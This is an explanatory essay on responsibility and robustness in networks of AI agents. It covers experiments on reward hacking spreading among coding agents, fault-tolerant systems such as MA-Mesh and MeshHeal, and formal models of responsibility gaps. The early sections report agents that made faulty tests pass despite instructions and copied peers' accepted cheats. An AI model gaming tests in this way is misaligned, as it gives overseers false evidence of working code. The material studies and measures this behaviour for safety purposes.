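The live trial also cannot show what any agent would have done without its peer's message. This problem is worse when agents choose what to read. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* notes that OpenAI's agents were unlikely to find the message board unless they were already exploring ways to cheat. Agents that found the board might therefore have cheated more than others even if it had been empty.

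Random assignment removes this difficulty. If chance decides which agents see a message, the two groups will be alike on average in every other way, so a large difference in their behaviour must come from the message. With AI agents, an experimenter can get much the same result by starting fresh copies of one model on the same problems and changing only what they see.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments of this general kind, each with its design and predictions fixed in writing beforehand. The experiments used six commercial models and 20,111 agents, most of which ran on GPT-5.6 Luna. That total counts an agent once for every round it played. Counting each agent only once in the two largest multi-round experiments reduces the total to about 12,400.

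Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that correct code would fail. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, which is a form of reward hacking (earning a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the grading). In the team experiments, agents did not give one another tasks, but they could open a shared file of their teammates' earlier code, usually with each submission labelled "accepted" or "rejected".

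Only 7% of agents cheated when working alone. In live teams, 94% of those that saw a teammate's accepted cheat went on to cheat, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

The gap between 94% and 4% probably overstates the effect of seeing a cheat. In these teams, the agents' own earlier choices determined what appeared in the file, and some problems may be more tempting than others. In the first round, when the file was empty, 33% of the agents cheated. The rate among agents with honest teammates was much lower, at 4%, which suggests that they tended to have less tempting problems, although seeing honest work may also have discouraged cheating.

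Better evidence comes from an experiment in which Vaid decided how many accepted cheats each agent would see.

| Model | No cheat in view | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% cheated | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

A single peer's cheat had a large effect on the other three models but none on Claude Opus 5.5, which reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see that a teammate's cheat had been accepted. Vaid notes that in other researchers' work an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did, so the ranking of models may depend on the setting.

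### Permission, method and warnings

An agent that sees a peer's cheat accepted might take it as permission or learn from it how to cheat, and Vaid found evidence of both. Telling lone agents that code passing the visible tests would be accepted led 30 of 68 to cheat, even though they saw no peer's work. Only 4 of 68 team agents cheated when they were given an empty file and no such statement. When Vaid showed agents an accepted cheat but added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96% to 68%.

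But 68% is still a majority, and those agents had little reason to think cheating was allowed. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway. These agents had at least learned a way to pass the test. The cheat's coming from a peer also mattered only a little. Agents copied it in all 84 cases when it appeared as a teammate's work, and in 72 of 84 when it appeared as their own earlier attempt.

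The Next Web's *100 DeepMind agents were told not to cheat. 14% did anyway* describes a similar case outside these experiments. A group of research agents worked on a platform that automatically added every accepted proof to a shared library. Agents searching the library for good techniques found one agent's fraudulent proofs instead.

Peers can also discourage cheating with warnings, as Doug tried to do with Mira, but warnings work much less well once the system appears to have approved the behaviour. In one of Vaid's experiments, after an honest agent posted a warning in the team chat, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat they had seen carried no label, and 82% did if it was labelled "accepted".

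The influence mostly disappeared without the original conversation. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat, 70% cheated again on a new problem in the same conversation, compared with 32% of those that had seen an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the earlier agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%. Mira apparently never wrote its new policy to memory, so these results give reason to doubt that the policy would have survived into a later session.

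### Networks of 256 agents

Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the latest code of six neighbours, without labels. Each network had one planted cheater and 64 planted honest agents. On one problem, when the honest agents stayed silent, the share of the other agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. When the honest agents posted warnings, the share in that later round was 12%.

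Of the agents with at least one cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the rest. Vaid placed the first cheater, but the agents' own behaviour then determined who else had a cheating neighbour, so this comparison is weaker causal evidence than the experiments with planted files. The spread also depended on the task. On a second problem, which accounted for about a third of the submissions, only the planted cheaters broke the rule.

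Some agents cheated before any of their neighbours had, but they may still have been reacting to their peers. In a follow-up experiment, 14% of agents cheated after seeing six honest teammates fail the test, while almost none did when given an empty file.

### Whether copying lessens responsibility

Vaid's figures allow a rough counterfactual test of whether a peer's cheat made the difference. Of every 100 Luna agents that saw one accepted cheat, 96 cheated, and about 44 would have cheated anyway, so the peer's cheat made the difference for about 52. For GPT-4.1, it made the difference for about 77 of the 86 in 100 that cheated. This assumes that seeing a cheat never deters an agent from cheating, and the figures don't show which agents would have cheated regardless.

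So an agent that starts the cheating can bear causal responsibility for many later cheats. This does not reduce the causal responsibility of the agents that copy it, because causal responsibility is not a fixed amount divided among agents. Each copier's cheat would not have happened if that copier had followed its instructions, as Claude Opus 5.5 did.

Whether a person in the same position would have an excuse depends less on whether they cheated first than on the messages they had received from the system. They could say that the authority that made the rule seemed to approve of breaking it if they had copied an accepted cheat, but not if they had copied a rejected one. Many of the agents that cheated first had also been told that passing code would be accepted, so they would have much the same excuse as those that copied an accepted cheat.

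The system's operators control those signals. An operator who knows these results can foresee that accepting one cheat will probably lead to more, and can be asked to explain why the first one passed the check. Vaid recommends labelling work as accepted only after it passes hidden tests, and making sure warnings reach the team before then.

Suppose that in the glove order B had seen in a shared log that another purchasing agent skipped its comparison with past orders and that the system marked that agent's order as successful. That agent gave B no task, so an investigator who followed only the chains A → B → C and A → B → D would not find it. B would still be the agent that skipped the check on the clinic's order, but whoever ran the log would also have to explain why it marked unchecked orders as successful.

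## MA-Mesh: what happens when an agent is removed

The July incident did not settle how much a network depends on particular agents. Researchers can test this by removing agents on purpose. In November 2026, a team at Sungkyunkwan University in South Korea did so and presented MA-Mesh, a system that replaces the agents it loses.

### What a network loses with a member

When an agent is removed, the network can lose the work that agent did, the information only it held, and the checks it made on other agents.

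In the glove order, the other agents can reach one another only through B. Without B, no agent is working on A's request, C cannot send its box count to anyone, and D never receives an instruction. If D disappears instead, A, B and C can still reach one another. B has the clinic's request and C's count, so it only has to find another agent that can pay. Replacing B is harder because the new agent would need the request, the count and a way to reach a payer, and only B had all three.

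The loss of B's check is the easiest to overlook. If A responded to B's removal by dealing with C and D directly, the clinic would still get its gloves and nothing would look broken, but nobody would compare new orders with past ones. The harm done by a removal also depends partly on what the agent was about to do. On the day of the mistaken order, losing D would have saved the clinic $3,600, since nobody could have paid for the 400 boxes.

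If C has a duplicate, C2, that can also count the stock, B can ask C2 when C stops. B can also ask both and compare their answers. If one reports 400 and the other 40, B can tell that something is wrong, but not which count is right. A third counter would let B go with the majority, but extra counters don't help if B itself is removed.

*Agents that Matter* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern by running small teams, mostly on GPT-5.4, with every possible combination of members missing. In a programming team, only the coder could edit the solution, and every combination without the coder scored zero. In an office-work team, two agents had the same role, and the second added nothing to the full team. Lu and colleagues also asked language models to predict how a team would perform without certain members. On planning tasks set in Minecraft, the predictions were wrong in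 30 to 52% of cases, mostly because the model expected success where the reduced team failed. Claims about what would have happened without an agent therefore need to be tested by running the team without it.

### Terminating agents at random

*MA-Mesh* (Lee, Kim and Woo, 2026) tests agents on four benchmarks: writing 21 programs with a graphical user interface (GUI), writing 20 web applications, answering questions that require web search and other tools (GAIA), and answering graduate-level science questions (GPQA-Diamond). On the two programming benchmarks, accuracy is the average share of automated tests that the finished program passes. The main experiments used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model from April 2025, so a current model might perform better.

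The researchers introduced three kinds of fault. With termination, each agent had a 30% chance of stopping mid-task and sending nothing further. With corrupted prompts, each agent had a 20% chance of receiving instructions with the words shuffled, or with 60% of them deleted or replaced by random characters. With corrupted outputs, the researchers damaged an agent's output in the same ways before other agents read it. Every run had at least one affected agent.

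The systems they compared organise their agents differently. MetaGPT has five fixed roles, from product manager to tester, which mostly work in sequence. AgentVerse recruits a team for each task and can recruit again if the result is poor. EvoMAC divides the coding among several agents and reorganises them after testing their code. C+I adds to MetaGPT two kinds of checker devised by Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *On the Resilience of LLM-Based Multi-Agent Collaboration with Faulty Agents*. These are the accuracies on the GUI task:

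| System | No faults | Agents terminated | Prompts corrupted | Outputs corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MetaGPT | 70.5% | 7.4% | 21.6% | 22.6% |
| C+I | 68.1% | 4.5% | 19.3% | 47.4% |
| AgentVerse | 66.5% | 32.9% | 44.6% | 37.9% |
| EvoMAC | 72.8% | 48.0% | 52.2% | 63.7% |
| MA-Mesh | 75.3% | 71.1% | 65.3% | 67.9% |

MetaGPT's collapse isn't surprising, because each role needs the work of the one before it and every run lost at least one member. It may have scored above zero only because some runs lost only the tester, after the code was written. EvoMAC held up better, though its accuracy under termination varied a lot between the three trials (standard deviation of 11 points).

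The C+I checkers made no useful difference here when agents stopped altogether, since they had no answers to correct. In the tests by Huang and colleagues, the same checkers had restored up to 96.4% of the performance that a coding team lost because of a faulty agent, whose bad answers they could correct.

### How MA-Mesh reviews and replaces an agent

MA-Mesh starts with an orchestrator, which splits the task, designs the team and writes the code that runs it. It gives every agent a proxy, software that sits between that agent and the others, so agents never contact one another directly.

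1. Before the run, the orchestrator decides whose proxies will review each agent's output, and by what criteria. The criteria reflect what the reviewer's own agent needs. When an architect agent writes a design, for example, the front-end developer's proxy looks for page templates and the back-end developer's proxy looks for data formats. An agent with no assigned reviewer gets a review from its own proxy.
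2. The proxy passes a request to its agent and starts a timer. If the agent doesn't answer in time, the process skips to step 5.
3. The reviewing proxies read the answer. If none of them objects, it goes on to the next agent.
4. If a reviewer objects, the agent gets its answer back with the feedback and tries again. After a set number of failed attempts, the process moves to step 5.
5. A meta-agent, which does no other work on the task, creates a replacement with a revised role description. The replacement receives the original inputs but none of the old agent's history, and the process returns to step 2.

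This failover restores the lost function. The checks also continue, because an agent's proxy reviews other agents on its behalf and keeps running when the agent stops. Most of the information is lost, which Lee and colleagues intend, so that a replacement does not inherit its predecessor's errors. Vaid's finding that cheating mostly did not carry over to fresh agents gives this reasoning some support.

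But a clean start works only if the original inputs contain what the replacement needs. In the glove order, a replacement for B that received only A's request would have to ask C to count again. If the old B had already told D to pay, the new B might have no record of it, and the clinic could pay twice.

### Which safeguard made the difference

Lee and colleagues switched off peer review, failover or the whole proxy to find out what each part contributed. The last column of the table shows the results on the Web task with all three faults at once, each with a 20% chance of affecting any given agent.

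| Version | No faults | Agents terminated | Prompts corrupted | Outputs corrupted | All three |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everything on | 59.7% | 54.0% | 53.1% | 54.1% | 49.8% |
| No peer review | 49.9% | 52.3% | 3.1% | 9.8% | 17.6% |
| No failover | 52.5% | 3.5% | 14.8% | 7.0% | 4.1% |
| No proxy | 46.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 8.9% | 0.0% |

When agents stopped, failover provided nearly all the protection, since the timer alone can detect a silent agent. Peer review mattered most when prompts were corrupted, because an agent with garbled instructions still answers on time and a reviewer has to read the answer to notice the problem. When outputs were corrupted, neither safeguard helped much without the other.

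Without peer review, MA-Mesh unexpectedly did better with all three faults (17.6%) than with corrupted prompts alone (3.1%). A termination may have helped by bringing in a replacement with a clean prompt, or the figures may be noisy because there are only 20 web tasks.

In the same test on science questions, termination did much less damage. With no proxy, accuracy fell from 58.6% to 50.0%, whereas on the Web task it fell to zero. On the Web task, agents build parts that other agents need. For science questions, MA-Mesh mostly arranges debates, in which several agents answer the same question, so the team has something like C2 built in.

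Simply restarting a terminated agent provides much of the benefit of MA-Mesh. Accuracy with restarts was 68.0% on the GUI task, against 71.1% for MA-Mesh, and 46.0% on the Web task, against 54.0%. Restarting failed when the fault was in the prompt. Lee and colleagues inserted an instruction that made an agent repeat itself until the timer ran out, and the restarted agent did the same. Accuracy on the Web task was then 13.4% with restarts and 57.5% with MA-Mesh.

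Both remedies depend on a new agent being able to do whatever the old one could. This is true in the experiment, where one system creates all the agents and gives them their tools, but it may not be true in an open mesh. If D's company switches D off, nobody else can restart it, and a substitute from another company would first need authority to spend the clinic's money.

### The parts that nobody removed

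In MA-Mesh, a central orchestrator designs the team and one meta-agent supplies every replacement, so the mesh is not leaderless. The orchestrator finishes its design before the agents start work, so losing it after that would matter less than losing the meta-agent or a proxy. Lee and colleagues assume that the proxies and the meta-agent are always available, and leave the handling of their failures to the underlying infrastructure. The 71.1% accuracy therefore applies to a network that can lose workers but not proxies or the meta-agent.

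In *MeshHeal*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2026) tried to do without such central parts. Each agent in their network deals only with its neighbours. A neighbour with the same ability scores every output three times. If the score is low or the three scores disagree, a committee of two takes over the review and can correct the output before anyone uses it. An agent that keeps scoring below its peers on the same kind of work becomes "watched" and then "isolated", and its neighbours send work elsewhere. They still give it an occasional test job and readmit it if it does well. *Taming "Zombie" Agents* (2026) explains that readmission matters because an agent that recovers may make an important contribution later, which earlier methods prevented by removing failing agents permanently.

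Chen and colleagues tested six agents, three for each of the two abilities that a task required, and secretly switched two of them to a much weaker model. MeshHeal's accuracy was then 83.9%. A system with a mandatory manager fell from 78.7% to 42.4%, but this is a harsh comparison because the experimenters had made the manager one of the two degraded agents. Symphony, which makes several plans in parallel and takes a vote, is a fairer comparison. It reached 80.7%, but generated and read more than twice as much text as MeshHeal.

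MeshHeal does not show what happens when an agent vanishes, though, because the degraded agents still answered and the software around an isolated agent kept relaying messages. In the glove order, B would no longer place orders but would still connect A, C and D. In a separate test, isolation came on average 8 tasks after one agent had degraded and 12 tasks after the other had. Until then, the reviewers had to catch the bad outputs one by one.

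### More agents, more links, different shapes

Adding members is the obvious protection against losing some. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *ResMAS*, measured how much it helps, using networks in which all agents answer the same question, read their neighbours' answers over several rounds and then vote. In each round, every agent has a probability *p* of giving a random answer. If F(p) is the network's accuracy at that error rate, its resilience is

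R = (1 / F(0)) × ∫₀¹ F(p) dp

Resilience is the average accuracy over all error rates, divided by the accuracy without errors. A network whose accuracy falls in a straight line from 80% to zero has a resilience of 0.5.

In 30 random networks, resilience generally rose with the number of agents and the number of links. But on hard mathematics problems, networks with 10 agents and 10 links ranged in resilience from 0.49 to 0.81, depending on the method used to design them. Doubling the agents and multiplying the links by six raised the best method's result only to 0.85. In an example from the weakest method, several agents fed into the same one and others had no links, while the best method gave every agent the same number. Part of the gap comes from the prompts, which in the best method also instructed agents to be wary of misleading answers from their neighbours.

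The resilience measure would give a perfect score of 1 to a network that is right 20% of the time at every error rate, so the score means little without the network's accuracy. An agent answering at random is also a different fault from an agent leaving, and every agent in these networks could attempt the whole question. The results are therefore evidence about adding a C2, but not about losing B.

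Huang and colleagues put one faulty agent at a time into six systems whose agents had distinct roles, running on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o. Performance dropped by 23.7% in linear systems, where each agent reports to the next, by 10.5% in flat ones, where all agents talk to one another, and by 5.5% in hierarchical ones. They attribute the smaller drop in hierarchical systems to a higher-level agent that sees several versions of an answer and can discard a bad one. They tested only two systems of each shape, so other features of those systems may also have affected the results.

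In both hierarchical systems, the faulty agent was a worker, not the agent above it. Huang and colleagues compared the two positions in other systems and found that faults did more damage in the agent that hands out tasks. MetaGPT scored 22.0 on writing code with a faulty product manager and 26.8 with a faulty coder. A hierarchy probably protects well against a faulty worker but poorly against a faulty manager, which fits the collapse of the managed system compared with MeshHeal.

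Duplicates have limits of their own. Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, point out that whatever combines the duplicates' answers can also fail. If it fails with probability *v*, and the majority is wrong with probability *m*, the system fails with probability

v + (1 − v) × m

Suppose the clinic had three counters, each independently wrong on 10% of orders. At least two would be wrong on 2.8% of orders. But if B mishandled the vote on 5% of orders, the overall failure rate would be 7.7%, and adding more counters could not bring it below 5%. If all three counters relied on the same faulty stock record, they would be wrong together and the vote would not help.

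Tunctürk and colleagues had three different models read chemical-hazard pages and took a majority vote. The weakest model failed in 30 of 90 runs, the middle one in 7 of 87, and the best in none. The vote failed in 1 of 90. It protected users from the weakest model's failures but had no clear advantage over using the best model alone, though users may not know in advance which model is best.

### Whether it is still the same system

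A network with failover could in principle finish a task with none of the agents that began it. Whether it would still be the same network depends on why one is asking. Philosophers have long asked a similar question about a ship whose crew has replaced every plank.

A network's roles and links are the first things to look at when predicting what it can do. Lu and colleagues compared removing an agent with giving its role to a different model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the Minecraft teams that had an orchestrator, removal made a few agents look vital, while replacement spread importance much more evenly. The teams needed an agent in those roles, but not necessarily the original one. The choice of model still matters. In the office-work teams, changing the model behind one to three selected agents raised success by 1.5 to 6.5 percentage points and increased the text processed by 19 to 73%.

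Responsibility for a removed agent's actions depends on its records and on an organisation that outlasts it. If a new agent replaces C after the miscount, it has none of C's history and cannot explain the figure of 400. C's operator can, if it stored the trace outside C. People can hold a company responsible for what its former employees did because the company persists and keeps records. A mesh that spans several companies has no comparable body of its own. If every agent in it were replaced, the roles would remain, but the organisations that ran the old agents would still have to answer for the order.

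### When an agent depends on a single supplier

Redundancy also affects how to judge the agents that remain. If B relied on C alone and C failed, B might be at fault for not having C2 as a backup. Burgess (2026) takes roughly this view in *Cooperation in Human and Machine Agents*, which draws on Promise Theory, a 2004 framework for systems of agents that nobody fully controls. Its basic rule is that an agent can make promises only about its own behaviour. A promise also has no effect unless the receiver accepts it, so the receiver has the final say over the outcome. Burgess calls this the Downstream Principle. Under this principle, a receiver whose supplier fails should blame its own policy, because it could have arranged for more than one supplier.

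Burgess therefore ties a dependent agent's causal responsibility to its freedom to obtain the service elsewhere. An agent with no alternative has "promised away its own independence". This sense of responsibility is narrower than the ordinary sense of having made a difference. Three versions of the glove order show how the two senses differ.

- C2 is available and would have counted 40 boxes, but B asks only C. B was free to go elsewhere, and doing so would have exposed the mistake. B is responsible in both senses.
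- C2 is available but reads the same faulty stock record as C. B is just as free as before, yet a second count would have changed nothing.
- No other agent can count the clinic's stock. B has no freedom to go elsewhere, but it could still have caught the mistake by comparing 400 boxes with past orders.

So the freedom to switch suppliers is neither sufficient nor necessary for making a difference. A defender of Promise Theory could reply that in the third version B broke one of its own promises by skipping the comparison, and that its dependence on C is a separate matter. That seems right, but then the definition covers only one of the ways B can be responsible. Burgess also holds that clients are always responsible for their own use of a service, since nobody forces them to use it. This is hard to reconcile with a definition that depends on having alternatives.

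The Downstream Principle is less convincing in a long chain. The clinic is downstream of everyone, so under the principle it would be responsible for the $3,600 loss. But the clinic dealt only with A, and it may not have known that C existed, let alone that C had no substitute. B's freedom to ask someone else also doesn't excuse C, whose miscount made a difference either way. Dividing the loss between them would require a separate rule.

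The definition is more useful before a failure, because it helps identify who could have arranged a backup. In MA-Mesh, every worker depends on the same meta-agent for its replacement, and no worker can choose a different one. Only the system's designers could have provided a second meta-agent.

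## Formal models of group decisions: when nobody, or more than one agent, is responsible

Burgess ties responsibility to an agent's freedom to find another supplier. Most formal work on group decisions asks instead what an agent could have done to prevent the outcome. Jiang and Naumov (2025), in *Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms*, give a strict version of this idea. In their model, each agent acts once, in a fixed order, knowing all the earlier moves. An agent is responsible for a bad outcome if:

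1. the bad outcome happened, and
2. given what earlier agents had done, the agent had an action that would have prevented the outcome whatever the later agents did.

A decision procedure has a responsibility gap if it can end badly with no agent responsible, and diffusion if it can end badly with more than one agent responsible.

The simple counterfactual test is weaker than Jiang and Naumov's definition because it requires only that a different action by one agent would have changed the outcome if everyone else had acted as they did. Jiang and Naumov require a guarantee, so an agent is not responsible if its better action would have worked only with help from agents acting after it.

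### A tree with a gap and a tree with diffusion

Suppose the clinic is about to run out of gloves. B decides whether to place an order, then D decides whether to pay. The bad outcome is that no gloves arrive.

| B's move | D's move | Outcome | Who could have guaranteed gloves? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orders | Pays | Gloves arrive | (no bad outcome) |
| Orders | Refuses | No gloves | D, by paying |
| Does not order | Either | No gloves | Nobody |

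The gap is in the last row. D could not have paid, because there was no order. B could have ordered, but D might then have refused to pay, so B could not guarantee the gloves. Jiang and Naumov's own example is clemency for death row prisoners, which in many US states requires the support of both a board and the governor. If the board refuses, neither body alone could have saved the prisoner.

Most people would still blame B for not ordering. Jiang and Naumov mention a rival definition under which B is responsible, because its action made the bad outcome certain. Whether a gap exists therefore depends partly on the definition of responsibility.

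The original glove order gives a tree with diffusion. Assume that B's comparison with past orders always catches a large error and that D pays whatever B tells it to.

| C's report | B's move | Outcome | Who could have guaranteed a correct order? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 boxes | Either | Correct order | (no bad outcome) |
| 400 boxes | Compares | Error caught | (no bad outcome) |
| 400 boxes | Skips | $3,600 lost | C, by reporting 40; B, by comparing |

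Jiang and Naumov consider diffusion undesirable because it can produce a "circle of blame" or lead each party to leave prevention to the others. In this example, however, diffusion results from having a second safeguard. If the clinic removed B's comparison, C alone would be responsible for any miscount, but the clinic would be more likely to lose money.

This trade-off is general. Jiang and Naumov's proofs imply that every bad outcome has exactly one responsible agent only if the first agent able to guarantee a good outcome also determines, with its move, whether the outcome is good or bad. If a later agent can still prevent the bad outcome and fails to, both are responsible. A designer who wanted to eliminate diffusion would therefore have to remove later agents' chances to correct an earlier agent's failure.

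Someone who was trying to obey the law can also count as responsible under this definition. Naumov's uncle braked at a yellow light, and a lorry too heavy to stop in time hit his car from behind. Only the uncle could have prevented the collision, by driving on, so he counts as responsible. The model contains only the two drivers' choices at the light and leaves out any earlier choice by the lorry driver about how closely to follow.

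The order of moves also affects who is responsible. In another of Jiang and Naumov's examples, a dance team must present a woman and a man in the same colour. Ann, Bob and Charles choose red, white and blue without consulting one another, and the judges disqualify the team. Nobody could have guaranteed a match, so there is a responsibility gap. If Ann chooses first, Bob and Charles can each match her, and both are responsible if neither does. If Ann chooses last, she can match either man, and she alone is responsible if she doesn't. But ordering the moves cannot close the gap in the clemency case, and it cannot remove diffusion that exists when everyone acts at once.

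### Checking a large network in advance

An operator might want to know before deployment whether a network can produce a responsibility gap. Jiang and Naumov note that, given the full decision tree, a computer can check this in time polynomial in the tree's size. But the tree grows exponentially with the number of agents, and fifty agents with two options each produce more than a quadrillion branches.

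A short logical formula can describe the same network, but checking the formula is hard. There is no gap if, *for every* sequence of moves that ends badly, *there is* an agent with an action that would have worked *for every* later response. Problems with this three-layer pattern form the complexity class Π₃. Jiang and Naumov prove that checking for gaps is Π₃-complete, or as hard as any problem in that class. Checking for diffusion is Π₂-complete, and the pattern for Π₂ has two layers.

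Checking that a network has neither problem is also only Π₂-complete, which is unexpected because this check seems to include the harder task. The complexity stays lower because networks with exactly one responsible agent for every bad outcome have the simple structure described above, in which one agent's move determines the outcome.

Unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt, no program can quickly check, for every large network, whether someone will always be responsible. Letting agents act repeatedly would not make the general problem easier, since acting once is a special case. But these results concern the worst case. A short chain may be easy to check, and designers can choose structures that are easy to check.

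### Degrees of responsibility

Jiang and Naumov's definition gives only a yes or a no. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, define a degree of responsibility between 0 and 1. An agent whose act did not cause the outcome has degree 0. Otherwise the degree is

1 / (k + 1)

where k is the least number of other changes needed before the agent's act becomes decisive. If a candidate wins a vote 11–0, five other voters must switch before any one vote decides the result, so each voter has degree 1/6. If the candidate wins 6–5, each of the six winning votes is already decisive and has degree 1.

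In the glove order, B and C each have a degree of responsibility of 1, because a correct count alone would have prevented the loss, and so would the comparison alone. Their degrees add up to 2, so they are not shares of the $3,600. *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014) makes the more general point that degrees of responsibility do not behave like probabilities.

D's degree depends on how the analyst builds the model. If D could have refused to pay, its payment was also decisive, so D has degree 1. If the model gives D no choice, D is not part of the calculation.

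### Two counters who are both wrong

Now suppose B asks two agents, C and C2, to count the stock. B orders the larger of their two figures to avoid shortages, and it has no past orders to compare them with. Both agents report 400 boxes when the clinic needs 40. Either error alone would have caused the loss.

Under the simple counterfactual test, neither C nor C2 is responsible for the loss. If only one of them had reported 40, B would still have ordered 400 because of the other's report. Yet the loss happened only because of their errors.

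Chockler and Halpern avoid this result by letting the analyst change something else first. If C2 had reported 40, C's report would have determined the order. That is one change, so k = 1 and C's degree of responsibility is 1/2. By the same reasoning, C2's is also 1/2.

Responsibility for a loss depends as much on B's rule for combining the counts as on the errors. If B orders the smaller of the two counts, the clinic loses money only when both counters report too many boxes, so either counter could have prevented the loss.

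| B's rule | Simple counterfactual test | Degree of each counter | Jiang and Naumov's definition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Order the larger figure | Clears both | 1/2 | Neither is responsible (gap) |
| Order the smaller figure | Implicates both | 1 | Both are responsible (diffusion) |

The counters make the same mistakes in each row. Ordering the smaller figure also has a drawback, because the clinic will run short whenever one counter reports too few boxes. Whoever chose B's rule is not in the table, because the rule is fixed in the model.

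The timing of the errors can also matter. In a standard example, Suzy and Billy throw rocks at a bottle and Suzy's hits first. Billy's throw would have broken the bottle a moment later, but it did not cause the break, so Chockler and Halpern give it a degree of responsibility of 0. C2 would also have degree 0 if B had placed the order as soon as C's figure arrived.

Suzy's degree is harder to settle because the analyst must decide which imaginary situations are reasonable before applying the formula. Her degree is 1 if the analyst may suppose that Billy would have missed even without Suzy's rock in the way. It is 1/2 if the analyst rules that out because Billy never misses.

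### Why blame is different

An agent can cause a loss that it had no reason to expect. Chockler and Halpern therefore define a degree of blame, which is the degree of responsibility the agent should have expected before it acted:

blame = the sum, over all situations the agent considers possible, of (probability of the situation) × (degree of responsibility in it)

In their example, ten marksmen fire at a prisoner. Only one rifle has live bullets, and nobody knows which. The marksman with the live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1, and the others have 0. But if each marksman thinks his own rifle is as likely as any other to have the live bullets, each has a degree of blame of 1/10.

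In the original glove order, if B thought there was a 10% chance that C's figure was badly wrong, B's blame for skipping the comparison is 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. If C also thought there was a 10% chance of an error, but expected B to catch four errors out of five, C's blame is 0.1 × 0.2 × 1 = 0.02. B and C both still have degree of responsibility 1.

C's low figure shows a weakness in the measure when agents work in chains. If each agent expects the next one to catch its errors, they can all have a low degree of blame for a loss that any of them could have prevented.

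One remedy is to judge blame by what the agent should have believed. Chockler and Halpern discuss a doctor who gives a patient a drug without knowing that it is dangerous for people with high blood pressure. Given what the doctor believed, the doctor's blame is zero, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the danger and checked. Similarly, if the clinic's past orders were all close to 40 boxes, checking them would have made B almost certain that 400 was wrong, so B's blame would be close to 1.

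This is still narrower than moral blame. Chockler and Halpern deliberately leave out the agent's intentions and whether it had a better alternative.

### Responsibility voids

Philosophers often call a responsibility gap a void. Braham and van Hees, in *Voids or Fragmentation*, hold a person morally responsible for an outcome if three conditions are met:

- **Agency.** The person can act intentionally, plan, and tell right from wrong.
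- **Causal relevance.** The person's action was a necessary part of some set of conditions that was enough to produce the outcome.
- **Avoidance.** The person had a reasonable alternative that was less likely to contribute to the outcome.

A responsibility void occurs when nobody involved meets all three conditions. Software may not meet the agency condition at all, so the other two are more useful for comparing AI agents.

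Both mistaken counters meet these two conditions even when B orders the larger figure. Each error was enough to produce the loss, and each counter could have made its own contribution less likely by counting correctly. Braham and van Hees do not require an agent to have had full control of the outcome, so they find no void where Jiang and Naumov find a gap. Their result seems closer to how people normally judge such cases, since people do not usually excuse a serious error because someone else made it too.

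Voids can still occur. Braham and van Hees describe two friends who arrange to meet but forget to say where. Two places are equally likely, and the friends go to different ones. Neither had an option with a better chance of success, so neither is responsible for the missed meeting.

An agreement can remove this kind of void. If the friends had settled on a café, whoever went elsewhere would be responsible. A shared convention could do the same. AI agents can often exchange messages before they act, so they should be able to avoid many simple coordination failures. But an agreement to cooperate doesn't help if the agents reasonably disagree about the facts, for instance because their records conflict.

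Another possible responsibility void comes from the way a group combines its members' opinions. *The problem of no hands* (Duijf and Van De Putte, 2021) describes a three-person committee that invites a job candidate only if she passes three tests by majority vote: being good at research, being good at teaching, and being expected to do her administrative duties. Each member thinks she fails one test, but each has a different test in mind. She therefore has a majority on every test, and the committee invites her even though every member thinks she should be rejected. The philosopher Philip Pettit has argued that in such cases no individual is responsible.

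Braham and van Hees reply that each member could have voted "no" on all three tests, and that this would have been the best way to avoid the invitation. They had already called claims of unavoidable shortfalls in responsibility "too quick" in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility* (2009). Their reply works only if members may vote against their real opinions, but many AI agents have instructions to report accurately. If an agent could avoid responsibility only by misreporting its findings, it is hard to call that a reasonable alternative, and there is again a responsibility void.

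Duijf and Van De Putte show that the right rules can exclude voids, provided members may vote untruthfully. A rule does this if each test always counts in the same direction, whatever the answers to the other tests. In their counterexample, a committee should approve a farm policy only if it creates no inequality and either produces a needed surplus or avoids an unneeded one. A surplus therefore counts for the policy in some cases and against it in others. If all three experts find that the policy would produce an unneeded surplus, they reject it. No expert had another vote that was sure to be at least as good at avoiding rejection, so nobody is responsible if the rejection proves wrong.

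Braham and van Hees prove that a procedure can avoid both voids and fragmentation only if one member is a dictator, able to force any outcome. Fragmentation means that members are responsible for different features of the result, as when one agent is responsible for the price of an order and another for its size. Braham and van Hees would accept fragmentation to avoid voids. That seems right for networks of agents with different jobs, although somebody then has to decide how much each feature matters.

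These models also leave out the option of holding the group itself responsible, which could fill a responsibility void in a company but rarely in an open peer-to-peer network of agents.

### Designing rules that leave no gap

Shi and Naumov (2025), in *A Graph-Theoretical Perspective on Law Design for Multiagent Systems*, ask how few actions a law must ban to ensure that someone is always responsible. In their example, three factories must each dump waste into a river once every three days, and the fish die if all three choose the same day. Without a law, no factory can guarantee on its own that the fish survive, so there is a responsibility gap: if the fish die, nobody is responsible.

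A law can prevent the harm with three bans, each forbidding a different factory from dumping on a different day. If everyone obeys, the fish survive. But a single ban, such as forbidding the first factory from dumping on day one, is enough to close the gap.

- If all three dump on day one, the first factory has broken the law and is legally responsible.
- If all three dump on day two or three, nobody has broken the law. But either of the other factories could have kept the fish safe by dumping on day one, so both are counterfactually responsible.

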